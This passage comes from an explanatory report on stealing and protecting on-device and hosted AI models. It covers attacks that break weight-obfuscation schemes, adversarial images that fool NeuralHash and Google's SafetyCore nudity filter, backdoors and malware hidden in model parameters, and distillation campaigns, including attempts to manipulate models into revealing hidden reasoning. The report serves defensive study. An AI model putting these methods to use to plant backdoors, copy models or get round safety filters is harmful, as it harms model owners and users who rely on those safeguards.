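A stronger disguise would cancel this gain. If the TEE added an independent random number to every weight, subtracting the effect of those numbers would take as many multiplications as the layer itself. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, use this example to explain why designers choose disguises with a simple structure, which the TEE can undo with little computation. Some designs try to avoid the extra computation by preparing the random numbers in advance, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed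 Noise* (2026) is about weaknesses in these designs.

### ArrowMatch: finding the original behind the disguise

The two weights of a doorbell neuron can be drawn as an arrow. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes the arrow's length, and shuffling the neurons changes its place in the list, but neither changes its direction. Wang and colleagues used this fact in an attack called ArrowMatch.

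The attack works on private models that a company fine-tuned from a public one, because fine-tuning barely changes the direction of the weight vectors. Wang and colleagues measured this change with cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The average distance between a private vector and the public vector it came from was 0.0006. The next closest public vector was at a distance of 0.80.

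Suppose the doorbell's maker started from a public model with the weights (0.52, 1.25) and (−0.72, 0.33). These arrows point at 67.4° and 155.4°. The attacker compares them with the two disguised vectors on the accelerator:

| Disguised vector | Direction | Angle to public neuron 1 | Angle to public neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2.202, 0.9) | 157.8° | 90.4° | 2.4° |
| (0.2, 0.508) | 68.5° | 1.1° | 86.9° |

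The first disguised vector must be the second neuron. Its length is 2.379 and its public counterpart's is 0.792, so the attacker multiplies it by 0.792 / 2.379, or about 0.333, and gets (−0.733, 0.300). The same method turns the other vector into (0.496, 1.260). Both results are closer to the private weights than the public weights are, because the attacker keeps the private direction and takes only the length from the public weights.

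ArrowMatch then corrects the lengths by briefly training the copy on the protected model's outputs. This takes less than 1 per cent as many examples as the original training set contains.

Wang and colleagues tested ArrowMatch on ViT-Base, which classifies pictures, and on three language models, BERT-Base, GPT2-Base and GPT2-XL, the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters. They protected the models with five published disguises, including ShadowNet. ArrowMatch put at least 99.98 per cent of the vectors in the right place in each of the 11 cases for which they report this figure.

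Copies made with ArrowMatch were on average 1.67 times as accurate as copies made without access to the private weights, from only the public model and the same few examples. An attacker with the undisguised weights would have reached 1.70 times that baseline's accuracy, so the disguises gave almost no protection.

Wang and colleagues think simple disguises may still be adequate for a model trained from scratch, because there is no related public model to compare it with. The result for fine-tuned models has been slow to spread. *From Models to Services* (2026), a November survey, still gives TransLinkGuard (2024) as an example of protecting a provider's model on a customer's hardware. TransLinkGuard, which only shuffles the vectors, was one of the five disguises that ArrowMatch defeated.

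### ArrowCloak and the attacks that followed

Wang and colleagues proposed a fix, ArrowCloak, that also changes the directions of the weight vectors. The TEE makes a secret vector, v, from a random combination of the private weight vectors, then adds a different multiple of v to each of them.

In the doorbell network, v could be the sum of the two neurons' weights, (−0.234, 1.57). Adding 6v to (−2.202, 0.9) gives (−3.606, 10.32). This vector is 42° from the wrong public neuron and 46° from the right one, so ArrowMatch picks the wrong one. To undo the change, the TEE multiplies v by the inputs, which gives 1.1624, and subtracts six times this from the accelerator's result of 6.8136. The result is −0.1608, the same number as before. Each layer requires roughly as much extra work as one additional neuron would.

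The table shows the accuracy of the attacker's copies in four of the 12 tests.

| Model and task | With the undisguised weights | ArrowMatch against ShadowNet | ArrowMatch against ArrowCloak | Without the private weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, pictures in 100 classes | 92.8% | 89.5% | 55.2% | 44.1% |
| BERT-Base, sentiment of a text | 91.9% | 91.4% | 73.5% | 55.3% |
| GPT2-Base, sentiment of a text | 91.3% | 89.9% | 52.9% | 48.9% |
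| GPT2-XL, sentiment of a text | 95.0% | 95.0% | 60.2% | 67.0% |

Across all 12 tests, the attacker's average advantage over a copy made without the private weights was 10 per cent with ArrowCloak, compared with 65 per cent with the best earlier disguise.

Wang and colleagues measured running times on a desktop computer with Intel's TEE, SGX. GPT2-XL took 23.3 seconds per input entirely inside the TEE, 6.4 seconds with ArrowCloak, and 4.3 seconds when the model was divided without disguising its weights. On average, ArrowCloak was 2.8 times as fast as the TEE alone and took 46 per cent longer than the undisguised version. Undoing the disguise accounted for 41 per cent of ArrowCloak's running time, and the graphics card's calculations for 16 per cent.

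*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) introduced ArrowRevelio, an attack that broke ArrowCloak about a year after it was proposed. The attack exploits the fact that ArrowCloak adds the same arrow, v, to every vector. It tells this shared direction apart by applying singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to hundreds of vectors, then removes the part of each vector that points along v.

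If v pointed straight up, this would be like looking only at the arrows' shadows on the floor. The shadows stay the same however far ArrowCloak pushes each arrow upwards, so the attacker can match the shadows of the disguised vectors to those of the public ones. Many of BERT-Base's vectors have 768 numbers, so removing one direction leaves 767 dimensions for matching. With only two weights per neuron, the shadows would all lie on one line and be hard to tell apart.

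ArrowRevelio matched between 99.92 and 100 per cent of the vectors in six models. It took 11.5 seconds for BERT-Base and needed no queries or training data. The copy of BERT-Base gave the same answer as the original 99.5 per cent of the time. Copies of an image generator were less exact, for example drawing recognisably the same emoji but with different details.

Wang and colleagues had also argued mathematically that ArrowCloak is secure. They showed that recovering its secrets can be written as a learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe to be hard. Liu and colleagues point out that, at most, this means a solution to learning with errors would break ArrowCloak. A proof of security has to show the converse, that anyone who breaks ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors.

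Adding more secret arrows helps, but the TEE has to correct for each one. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on BERT-Base and calculated the extra arithmetic as a share of what the TEE would need to run all the protected layers itself:

| Secret arrows | Extra arithmetic in the TEE | Copy agrees with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 95.5% |
| 128 | 25% | 90.0% |
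| 256 | 50% | 74.4% |
| 512 | 100% | 48.1% |

The task has only two answers, so 48 per cent agreement is no better than guessing. But at that point the trusted execution environment (TEE) is doing as much arithmetic as it would without the accelerator.

A month later, Zhou and colleagues showed that seven published methods of disguising weights all consist of the same four operations: shuffling vectors, scaling them, changing a small share of the weights, and adding a mask built from a few shared directions. Their attack, Collapse, removes the mask by comparing at least four disguised versions of the same weights. Some designs change their secret keys regularly as a precaution, which produces these versions.

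Zhou and colleagues tried Collapse on five of the disguises, including ArrowCloak and *LoRO*, and on a combination of all four operations. The copies averaged between 90.0 and 90.6 per cent accuracy for every disguise, compared with 91.1 per cent with undisguised weights and 62.5 per cent without the private weights. *LoRO* had looked attractive because it made models only 1.49 times slower.

Zhou and colleagues propose another repair, which mixes the vectors with one another. Its overhead is about the same as ArrowCloak's, and it reduced the copies' average accuracy to what an attacker achieves without the private weights. They acknowledge that they tested it only against the existing form of Collapse. ArrowCloak had also looked safe when its designers tested it against the attack it was meant to stop.

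Wang, Guan and colleagues write in *SLIM* that the secure schemes are slow because they exchange data with the TEE so often, and that the fast ones are insecure. *SLIM* and *Amulet* (2025) are both designed to be secure and fast. *Amulet* needs only two exchanges per answer and has a proof of security. Given what happened to ArrowCloak's argument, independent attempts to break these schemes will be more informative than their designers' own tests.

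### Protecting the accelerator as well

The weights must be disguised only because the accelerator is outside the protected area. ASGARD brings the accelerator inside with virtual machines instead of TrustZone. A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating system, runs the model in a virtual machine whose memory the phone's main operating system cannot read. It also assigns the accelerator to that virtual machine, which can use the manufacturer's ordinary driver. An IOMMU restricts which memory the accelerator can reach.

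Among earlier systems that use an accelerator from within TrustZone, GPUReplay (2022) can only repeat tasks recorded beforehand, and StrongBox (2022) requires changes to the phone's most privileged firmware. Moon and colleagues built ASGARD on the RK3588S, a commercially available chip with an NPU, without changing the chip maker's software.

ASGARD loses time mainly through interruptions. When the accelerator reaches an operation it does not support, it interrupts the processor, which has to exit the virtual machine and re-enter it. Moon and colleagues rearranged the work to cause fewer interruptions. For the object detector SSD-MobileNetV1, this cut the number of exits from 13 to 2, and the protected model ran 1.36 per cent faster than the unprotected one. That was their best case, but they describe the delay as negligible in general.

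Moon and colleagues assume an attacker who controls all the ordinary software on the phone but has no instruments for probing the hardware. ASGARD does not protect against someone who reads the memory chips or taps the bus, although they note that extra hardware could add this protection.

Other designs build the isolation into the accelerator. Graviton proposed this for graphics processors in 2018, and NVIDIA's Hopper generation now has it. *From Models to Services* reports a slowdown on Hopper of less than 7 per cent for most queries to language models, and close to zero for large models and long texts. Most of the delay comes from encrypting the traffic between the CPU and the graphics card. But Hopper cards are for servers, and the phones and cameras that most need such isolation do not have them.

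All these designs also depend on the TEE or hypervisor not leaking secrets. *From Models to Services* lists two long-known threats to TEEs, side channels and transient-execution attacks, which exploit work that a processor does speculatively and then discards. Zhou and colleagues leave both out of their tests. Flaws in the protected software are another danger. On the Armv8-A chips that ASGARD targets, privileged software in the Secure World can read everything in the Normal World, including ASGARD's hypervisor, so a flaw in that software could also expose the model. A secret can also leak from elsewhere on the chip, as the key to the encrypted weights did on Tesla's HW4 computer.

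### Obfuscating the file and marking the model

Obfuscation makes a model's file harder to understand and needs no special hardware. Nayan and colleagues list several obfuscation tools. MACE turns the model into C++ code, and NCNN removes all text from the file. With MindSpore, the model gives meaningless answers unless the app has the details of how it was scrambled. MMGuard adds an extra input to the model, which gives wrong answers unless it receives a secret token.

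Nayan and colleagues consider such tools effective against large-scale extraction, because a script can no longer recognise and load the file. They are weaker against an attacker who concentrates on one app. Removing the text leaves the parameters in place, decompilers such as BTD and NeuroDeX can turn some compiled models back into layers, and DeMistify does not need to read the file. A secret token has the same weakness as a decryption key, because the app has to supply it while the attacker is watching.

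Watermarking helps a model's owner prove theft after it happens, but doesn't prevent it. The owner changes a few parameters so that the model gives a preset answer to a secret trigger, such as a picture with a small square in one corner. If a rival's app gives the same answer to the trigger, it probably contains a copy of the model.

Many app developers lack the expertise to watermark their models, so *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that app stores do it for them. A .tflite model is read-only and does not support further training, so its tool rebuilds an editable version from the published description of the file format, then calculates the necessary changes in a single pass without training. In tests on three image classifiers, the watermark worked more than 80 per cent of the time in every setting.

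The researchers then tried the method on 403 apps from Google Play and successfully watermarked the models in 327 of them (81 per cent), including apps that recognise skin cancer and banknotes. This shows that an app store could add watermarks widely, but not that doing so would help catch many thieves. Huang and colleagues argue that a thief who does not know the trigger can only add a second watermark, which leaves the first one readable. A copy trained on the model's outputs might still lose the original watermark.

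The surveys of published apps found the same model in different companies' apps, but this did not show whether one company had copied the other. Watermarks could help, because a mark unique to one app would show where a copy came from. The mark would not show who developed the model, though, and many apps contain public models that the app's developer does not own.

### Re-running published attacks and defences

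In Tsiatsikas and colleagues' review of 71 works, about half of the defence papers deal with stolen models or other intellectual property, compared with a quarter of the attack papers. Developers would still struggle to use much of this work. In 2024, Nayan and colleagues looked for the code of 25 attacks and 25 defences. Two graduate students then had up to a week per project to reproduce the published results.

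| Type of project | Projects | Code available | Results reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on app files and memory | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Attacks through side channels, buses and memory flaws | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| Attacks through queries | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Protection of app files | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| TEEs and protection against side channels | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Protection against copying through queries | 5 | 4 | 4 |

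Overall, they found code for 10 attacks and 18 defences, and reproduced the results of 8 of the attacks and 16 of the defences. Companies and their user communities maintain six of the seven file protections, which helps explain why those all worked. CSI NN, the Hermes attack and the scan-chain attack were among the attacks without public code, so other researchers cannot easily check those results.

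Nayan and colleagues also tried nine projects on models from their own collection of Android apps, which was a harder test than reproducing results on each project's own examples. Only two worked. Using ModelXRay, they found that 34 per cent of the distinct models were unprotected, or 49 per cent counting duplicates, and that the unprotected share rose between 2020 and 2023. A package for AES encryption worked on all five model files they gave it and took about a tenth of a second for a typical small app.

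The others failed mostly for practical reasons. DeepSniffer, which infers a model's layers from its memory traffic, could not process the log files of real models. DeepSteal supported only four outdated architectures. ML-Doctor, a set of query attacks, could not load any of the eight models that had the right format. ShadowNet worked on three standard classifiers in an emulated TEE, but each model needed several manual preparation steps, and the researchers could not test it on their own collection of models.

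These failures show that the tools are hard to use, not that the underlying attacks or defences are wrong. A determined attacker could spend months on the problems that two students failed to solve in a week.

Nayan and colleagues also measured energy use. Encrypting a model with AES used about 3 joules, while two attacks and two defences against copying through queries used about 30 joules each. A 15 watt-hour phone battery holds 54,000 joules, so a single run of any of these would not drain it noticeably. The researchers suggest that the power used by an attacker who sends 10,000 queries might reveal the attack, but if the attacker owns the phone, there is no other user to notice.

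### Which protection each attacker calls for

Encrypting and obfuscating the model file can delay the device's owner from extracting the parameters. Keeping them secret for longer requires running the whole model, including the part on the accelerator, where the owner's software cannot reach it, as ASGARD and *TZ-LLM* do. If the private part of the model is small, protecting only that part may be enough. Wang and colleagues describe TEESlice, which keeps the private weights in the TEE and sends the rest to the accelerator, but requires extra training of the model. LoRA tables might suit this approach because they are small. Owners can still train a functional copy on the model's answers, and Wang and colleagues say that TEE designs do not aim to prevent this.

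The main defenses against an attack by another program on the device are system updates, accelerators that clear their memory between programs, and checks on the addresses that an accelerator uses. Encrypting the model's file would not have stopped GPUBreach, because it read the weights from memory.

A device that has to withstand an attacker with laboratory equipment needs encrypted memory and keys that never leave the hardware. If its power use or electromagnetic radiation reveals the weights, it also needs masking or shuffling. ASGARD's virtual machines provide none of these. A watermark can help after an attacker in any of the three positions steals the model, but only if the owner finds the copy and can query it.

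## What people have done with extracted models

Publicly documented uses of extracted models are rare. In one Chinese lawsuit, the courts found that a company had used a competitor's model in its own app. In two other cases, outsiders took image-checking models from Apple's and Google's phone software and made pictures that fooled the models. Researchers have also fooled dozens of ordinary apps in experiments and hidden harmful changes in models' parameters.

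### A cartoon effect in a rival app

On 15 June 2020, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, introduced an effect that redraws people's faces as cartoon characters while they film. The model's training data paired real photographs with cartoon faces that artists had drawn by hand. Seven weeks later, the rival app B612 introduced a very similar effect. Douyin's operator sued B612's operator, Yiruike, for more than 5 million yuan, claiming that Yiruike had copied the model's architecture and parameters.

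A court in Beijing's Chaoyang district awarded Douyin 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the decision on 31 March 2025, according to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*. An official casebook from Beijing, *科技法治典型案例集* (2026), describes the evidence:

- Yiruike could have had access to Douyin's effect.
- The cartoons from both apps had the same style, details and flaws.
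- Technical experts found that the two models were highly alike in architecture, resolution, activation functions and the data in their convolutional layers.
- Yiruike replied that another company had developed its model independently, but could not provide valid records of the design, training data or tuning.

The matching models are stronger evidence of copying than the similar cartoons. Two teams might develop a similar style independently, but they would be very unlikely to end up with the same parameters, because training usually starts from random numbers. The app store surveys could not show who had copied whom, but in this case the launch dates and missing development records helped to settle it.

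The courts concluded that Yiruike had very probably used Douyin's model directly. They did not explain in their published summaries how Yiruike obtained it. The effect works in real time, which suggests that the model runs on the phone and that Yiruike could have copied it from the app.

### Which laws protect parameters

Douyin also accused Yiruike of copyright infringement, but won only under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law. The appeal court reasoned that Douyin had invested heavily in the training data and in adjusting the model, and that the resulting architecture and parameters had brought it users and income. Yiruike had avoided the expense of training by using them directly, and had then competed for the same users. The court considered this a breach of accepted business ethics.

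The Beijing casebook calls this the first final judgment in China to protect a model's architecture and parameters. In September 2025, the Supreme People's Court added it to a list of typical cases, which it publishes to help courts apply the law consistently (China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*). The casebook also warns judges not to apply this law too broadly. Models may legitimately resemble each other because their developers studied the same public technology or lawfully improved it.

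Another case in the casebook shows how a trade secret claim can fail. A company had collected 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech recordings, and a competitor offered 200 hours of them for download without permission. The dispute was about data, not parameters, but the company made several legal arguments that a model's owner might also use.

| Legal basis | Douyin's model | Speech recordings |
|---|---|---|
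| Copyright | Not protected | Not protected, because the selection and arrangement were not original |
| Trade secret | Not the basis of the ruling | Not protected, because the owner had already published the 200 hours |
| Unfair competition | 1.6 million yuan, including costs | 102,300 yuan, including costs |

A developer who puts a readable model in a public app might face the same objection to a trade secret claim, since anyone can download the file. Neither ruling settles this. Encrypting the model would at least help show that the developer had tried to keep it secret.

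Both rulings also concern competing businesses. They may not help against a hobbyist who posts a model's parameters online, and courts outside China may decide differently.

### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people upload to iCloud. The plan relied on NeuralHash, a neural network that converts a picture into a 96-bit number called a hash. A resized or compressed copy should have the same hash as the original, and a different picture should have a different hash.

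Apple (2021) describes the system in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*. The phone would compare each photo's hash with an encrypted list of hashes of illegal images. Apple's servers could decrypt the matches only once an account had about 30 of them, and employees would check the pictures before Apple reported anyone. NeuralHash was part of the operating system, which Apple presented as an advantage because security researchers could inspect it.

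On 18 August, a GitHub user called AsuharietYgvar published a method for rebuilding NeuralHash, after finding it in iOS 14.3, an existing version of the iPhone's software. The user's tool converted the model to ONNX, an open format that many programs can run, according to Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*. Within hours, Cory Cornelius had produced a collision, which is a pair of different images with the same hash. Having the parameters makes this easier, because an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the hash and adjust one image step by step until its hash matches the other's.

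Apple replied that the rebuilt model was not the final version. It also said that a second, secret algorithm on its servers would check any account that passed the 30-match threshold, to reject manipulated pictures (9to5Mac). This seems plausible, since the developer Brad Dwyer found that CLIP, a general-purpose image model from OpenAI, could easily tell the two colliding images apart.

Researchers disagreed about how much the collision mattered. One expected the final version to have collisions too, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Another, Nicholas Weaver, thought attackers could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers. To get someone's account flagged, an attacker would need the secret hashes of illegal images and more than 30 pictures that matched them, and the pictures would still not fool a human reviewer.

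The collision weakened Apple's assurance that the chance of wrongly flagging an account was less than one in a trillion. Apple based this figure partly on a test in which 100 million ordinary photos produced three false matches. The figure covers only accidental matches, and the system would have depended on the secret hashes, the second algorithm and the human reviewers to guard against deliberate ones.

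Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* that Apple later withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security, but that NeuralHash remains on all its devices and Apple has not disclosed its current purpose. They also found a weakness that attackers can exploit without knowing NeuralHash's design, so keeping the parameters secret would not have hidden it from anyone who could run the model. With an ideal 96-bit hash, finding a collision by chance should take about 2⁴⁸ (281 trillion) pictures. They found several collisions after 2¹⁶ (65,536) pictures, all of faces. With random hashes, the chance of any collision among that many pictures would be about 1 in 37 billion billion.

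### Google's filter for explicit pictures

SafetyCore is an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024. When Google Messages receives a picture, SafetyCore's on-device model checks it for nudity, and the app blurs explicit pictures and displays a warning. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) extracted this model from a Pixel 6. The model was an unencrypted file in LiteRT's format, so they did not need to watch the service run.

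To calculate gradients, they converted the file with REOM, Zhou and colleagues' converter. REOM also turned the 8-bit integers back into decimal numbers, and the converted file behaved almost the same as the one on the phone.

An attacker can use gradients to find which small changes to an input will affect the output most. If the doorbell network's inputs are 0.4 for brightness and 0.8 for motion, the attacker can tell from the parameters that reducing either one will reduce the score. Reducing both by 0.1 lowers it from 0.757 to 0.571. SafetyCore's model has 150,528 inputs, because it receives pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Across that many inputs, changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a different answer.

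Guyomard and colleagues altered three harmless pictures this way. They matched the pictures to the model's input size and avoided JPEG compression, which would have removed some of the changes. They then sent the pictures through Google Messages, which blurred all three. They state that the same method can stop the app from blurring explicit pictures, but for ethical reasons they do not show an example.

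The researchers also tried to reconstruct typical training pictures from the parameters, and failed. They think this was probably because the training pictures in each category were too varied. All Android phones use the same SafetyCore model, so the researchers argue that pictures prepared with one phone should work on the others, at least until Google changes the model. The paper does not report a response from Google.

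### Fooling ordinary apps

Before tools such as REOM existed, attackers needed a trainable substitute for a model they had taken from an app. Many developers start from a public model, so in *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) searched TensorFlow Hub for the closest match to an app's model and used it to prepare altered pictures. The pictures fooled all 10 apps tested.

Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, built a closer substitute in four steps:

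1. They extracted the app's model and compared its layers with those of public models. If the structures were at least 80 per cent similar, they treated the public model as its likely origin.
2. They compared the parameters layer by layer. Identical layers were ones the developer had left unchanged, which showed how the developer had adapted the public model.
3. They adapted the public model in the same way, but trained it only to distinguish the class they wanted to attack from the one the app most often confused it with. The app's list of labels told them what pictures to collect for this.
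4. They altered pictures until they fooled the substitute, then tried them on the app.

Researchers found 53 apps with adapted public models and fooled 38 of them (72 per cent). The table shows three of the apps, with 50 altered pictures for each.

| App | Class attacked | Pictures misclassified | Example of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer recognition | Melanoma | 47 | Healthy skin |
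| Traffic sign recognition | Stop sign | 38 | Speed limit |
| Banknote recognition for blind people | 500 rupees | 28 | 2,000 rupees |

The attack failed on some apps because the list of labels was missing, and on others because the researchers could not find enough pictures for an unusual task, such as recognising prostate cancer.

REOM removes the need for a substitute. Phone models contain steps that ordinary training software cannot process, such as conversions between decimal numbers and 8-bit integers. REOM removes some of these steps, translates others into trainable equivalents, and corrects inputs that standard conversion tools assign to the wrong place. Using the converted models, Zhou and colleagues achieved an attack success rate of 89 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for earlier substitutes, with changes a hundred times smaller. The 72 per cent for Smart App Attack is not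 comparable with these rates because it is the share of apps in which the attack worked at all.

Fooling a model in an experiment is easier than harming one of its users. In their 2026 review, Huang and colleagues point out that users normally control the input to the models on their phones. Someone checking a mole, for example, photographs their own skin, so an attacker would have to tamper with the picture or the app. The danger is greater when the attacker supplies the picture, as with a filter for incoming messages.

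### Changing the parameters

An attacker can also alter an extracted model and put it back into an app. In the doorbell network, changing the first neuron's output weight from 0.9 to 0.3 would lower the score for the same visitor from 0.757 to 0.147, so the camera would probably miss them. Such a crude change would soon attract attention, so researchers have looked for alterations that preserve the model's normal behaviour.

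TYPHON (2026) rebuilds the model in editable form and calculates new weights without training, much as Huang and colleagues do to add watermarks. The altered model can perform worse or contain a backdoor that makes it give a wrong answer when it receives a particular trigger.

The hard part is finding the few weights that control the behaviour the attacker wants to change. In a 2026 review, Huang and colleagues call TYPHON the first practical attack of this kind on phone models, but they give no success rates, and Huang also led the work on TYPHON.

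*MalModel* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide malicious software in a model's parameters. The researchers replaced some of the parameters' bytes with the malicious program, which reduced the model's accuracy by as little as 0.35 per cent. In a real app, the program could read the user's text messages and take screenshots. None of the scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, detected it. They report that the method worked on 41 per cent of the apps with on-device models.

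Changing the file on one's own phone affects nobody else, so an attacker would still have to distribute the altered model, for example in a modified copy of the app. Both studies were experiments and do not show that criminals have used these methods.

### How common theft is, and what the models are worth

The small number of known cases is weak evidence of how often people steal models, because someone who copies a file from their own phone leaves no record with the developer. The owner may learn of the theft only if the copy appears in a public product and behaves recognisably like the original, as the cartoon effect in B612 did. A company that used a stolen model only for its own internal work would be much harder to catch. Thieves also have good reason to keep quiet, unlike the researchers who published their extractions of NeuralHash and SafetyCore's model.

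There is better evidence that many models in apps are not worth stealing. Huang and Chen extracted 1,345 models from 394 Android apps, and 1,120 of them (83 per cent) were unmodified Google models for detecting faces, barcodes and text. In 280 of the apps, these were the only models. Other surveys also found widespread reuse of public models, although Huang and Chen's sample includes only LiteRT models and is more than four years old.

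A model that is worthless to a competitor can still be useful to someone who wants to make it give wrong outputs. Smart App Attack relied on the apps' models being similar to public ones, which also makes them less worth copying. Few companies would pay for a copy of SafetyCore's model, but people could use one to work out how to get explicit pictures past the filter.

The published cases and app experiments also mostly involve image models. In the 2026 review, Huang and colleagues describe the security of phone models for other tasks, including language, as largely unexplored. GPUBreach and ArrowMatch have extracted language models' parameters, but in laboratory tests on public models or models the researchers had adapted themselves. A company's private language model would be a more attractive target than most of the image classifiers because it costs far more to train.

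## How taking capabilities from cloud-hosted models differs

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so a customer never receives its file and cannot copy it from storage, search an app's memory for it or hold a probe over the chip. An outsider can instead train another model on the hosted model's answers or break into the data centre. Researchers have also calculated some of the actual parameters of hosted language models from their output scores, but only those of the last layer.

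### What an outsider can see

Customers use a hosted model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes these services as taking inputs and returning outputs without revealing the model's architecture or parameters. The output is normally just the answer, though some services also give the probabilities of the most likely words.

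A cloud provider can charge for every request, look for suspicious patterns in the requests, alter the answers and close the user's account. Someone who queries a model on their own device faces none of these controls.

Providers also usually hide the intermediate steps that many language models write while working through a problem, and show customers only a summary. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), the full steps can contain information missing from the answer, which makes them especially valuable for training another model.

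### Why distillation copies abilities but not parameters

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. With language models, the distiller collects the teacher's answers to many prompts, then adjusts the student's parameters so that it becomes more likely to write the same word fragments. Training minimises

loss = −Σ ln p(tᵢ)

where p(tᵢ) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's i-th fragment, based on the prompt and the fragments before it. If the student gives the teacher's choice a probability of 0.2, that fragment adds 1.61 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.8 reduces this to 0.22.

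The teacher's parameters do not appear in the formula. The student can have fewer layers or a different architecture, and it starts from its own parameters, so the result is at best a functional copy. AI companies routinely distil their own models this way to make smaller, cheaper versions.

The copied abilities can extend beyond the subjects of the collected answers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distillation was found to be able to help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers contained little about those subjects. The teacher's safeguards do not transfer with these abilities.

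OpenAI tested how much a model's hidden reasoning helps someone copy it by training two copies of the same student model on coding and defensive security tasks. One copy was trained on the teacher model's exact reasoning, and the other only on what a customer would see. The first copy usually did better initially. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the most computing power tested and did worse than the other copy with less, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Hiding the reasoning therefore limits what a copier can learn, but the visible answers still help.

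According to *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2024), an attacker's success depends more on having data similar to the original model's training data than on choosing queries cleverly. Such data are expensive to collect, so copying a model often saves less than earlier research assumed. The need for similar data may help explain why several companies accused of distillation in 2026 allegedly sent their own customers' conversations to the teacher model. Those conversations are realistic examples of what people ask a chatbot or coding assistant to do.

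### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Its September report described much larger campaigns.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
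| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Two groups, one of nearly 5,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
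| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |

The campaigns in the September report total about 190 million exchanges (each a request and its answer), compared with over 16 million in February. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. Not every exchange became training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also used Claude to serve customers who thought they were using the companies' own models, and Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

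Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, known as transfer stations, that open accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary ones. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. SenseTime, another Chinese company, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

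OpenAI reported a smaller campaign in which users tried to manipulate its models into revealing their hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but was not sure that all the users belonged to one group, and did not say how many requests succeeded. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that nobody broke the company's encryption or entered a database.

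In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They judged that the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but those two models came out later that year. Neither can have helped train the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025.

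### How the accused replied

Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, called the US accusations groundless and stigmatising, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). China also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the accusations to hold back Chinese AI (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). In July, Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation, but the US agencies state that it trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

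DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Fox News when it published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* in February. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment in October.

The providers have good evidence that someone collected answers on a large scale, because they can see the volume of requests, the repeated prompts and the shared payment methods. Outsiders have less reason to be sure who did it, since the providers compete with the companies they accuse and keep the logs to themselves. Anthropic reports, for example, that request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. The US agencies' advisory adds support, although the providers may have supplied some of its evidence.

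Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the accused companies' gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but Fox News reports that Anthropic could not quantify them precisely.

### The latest countermeasures

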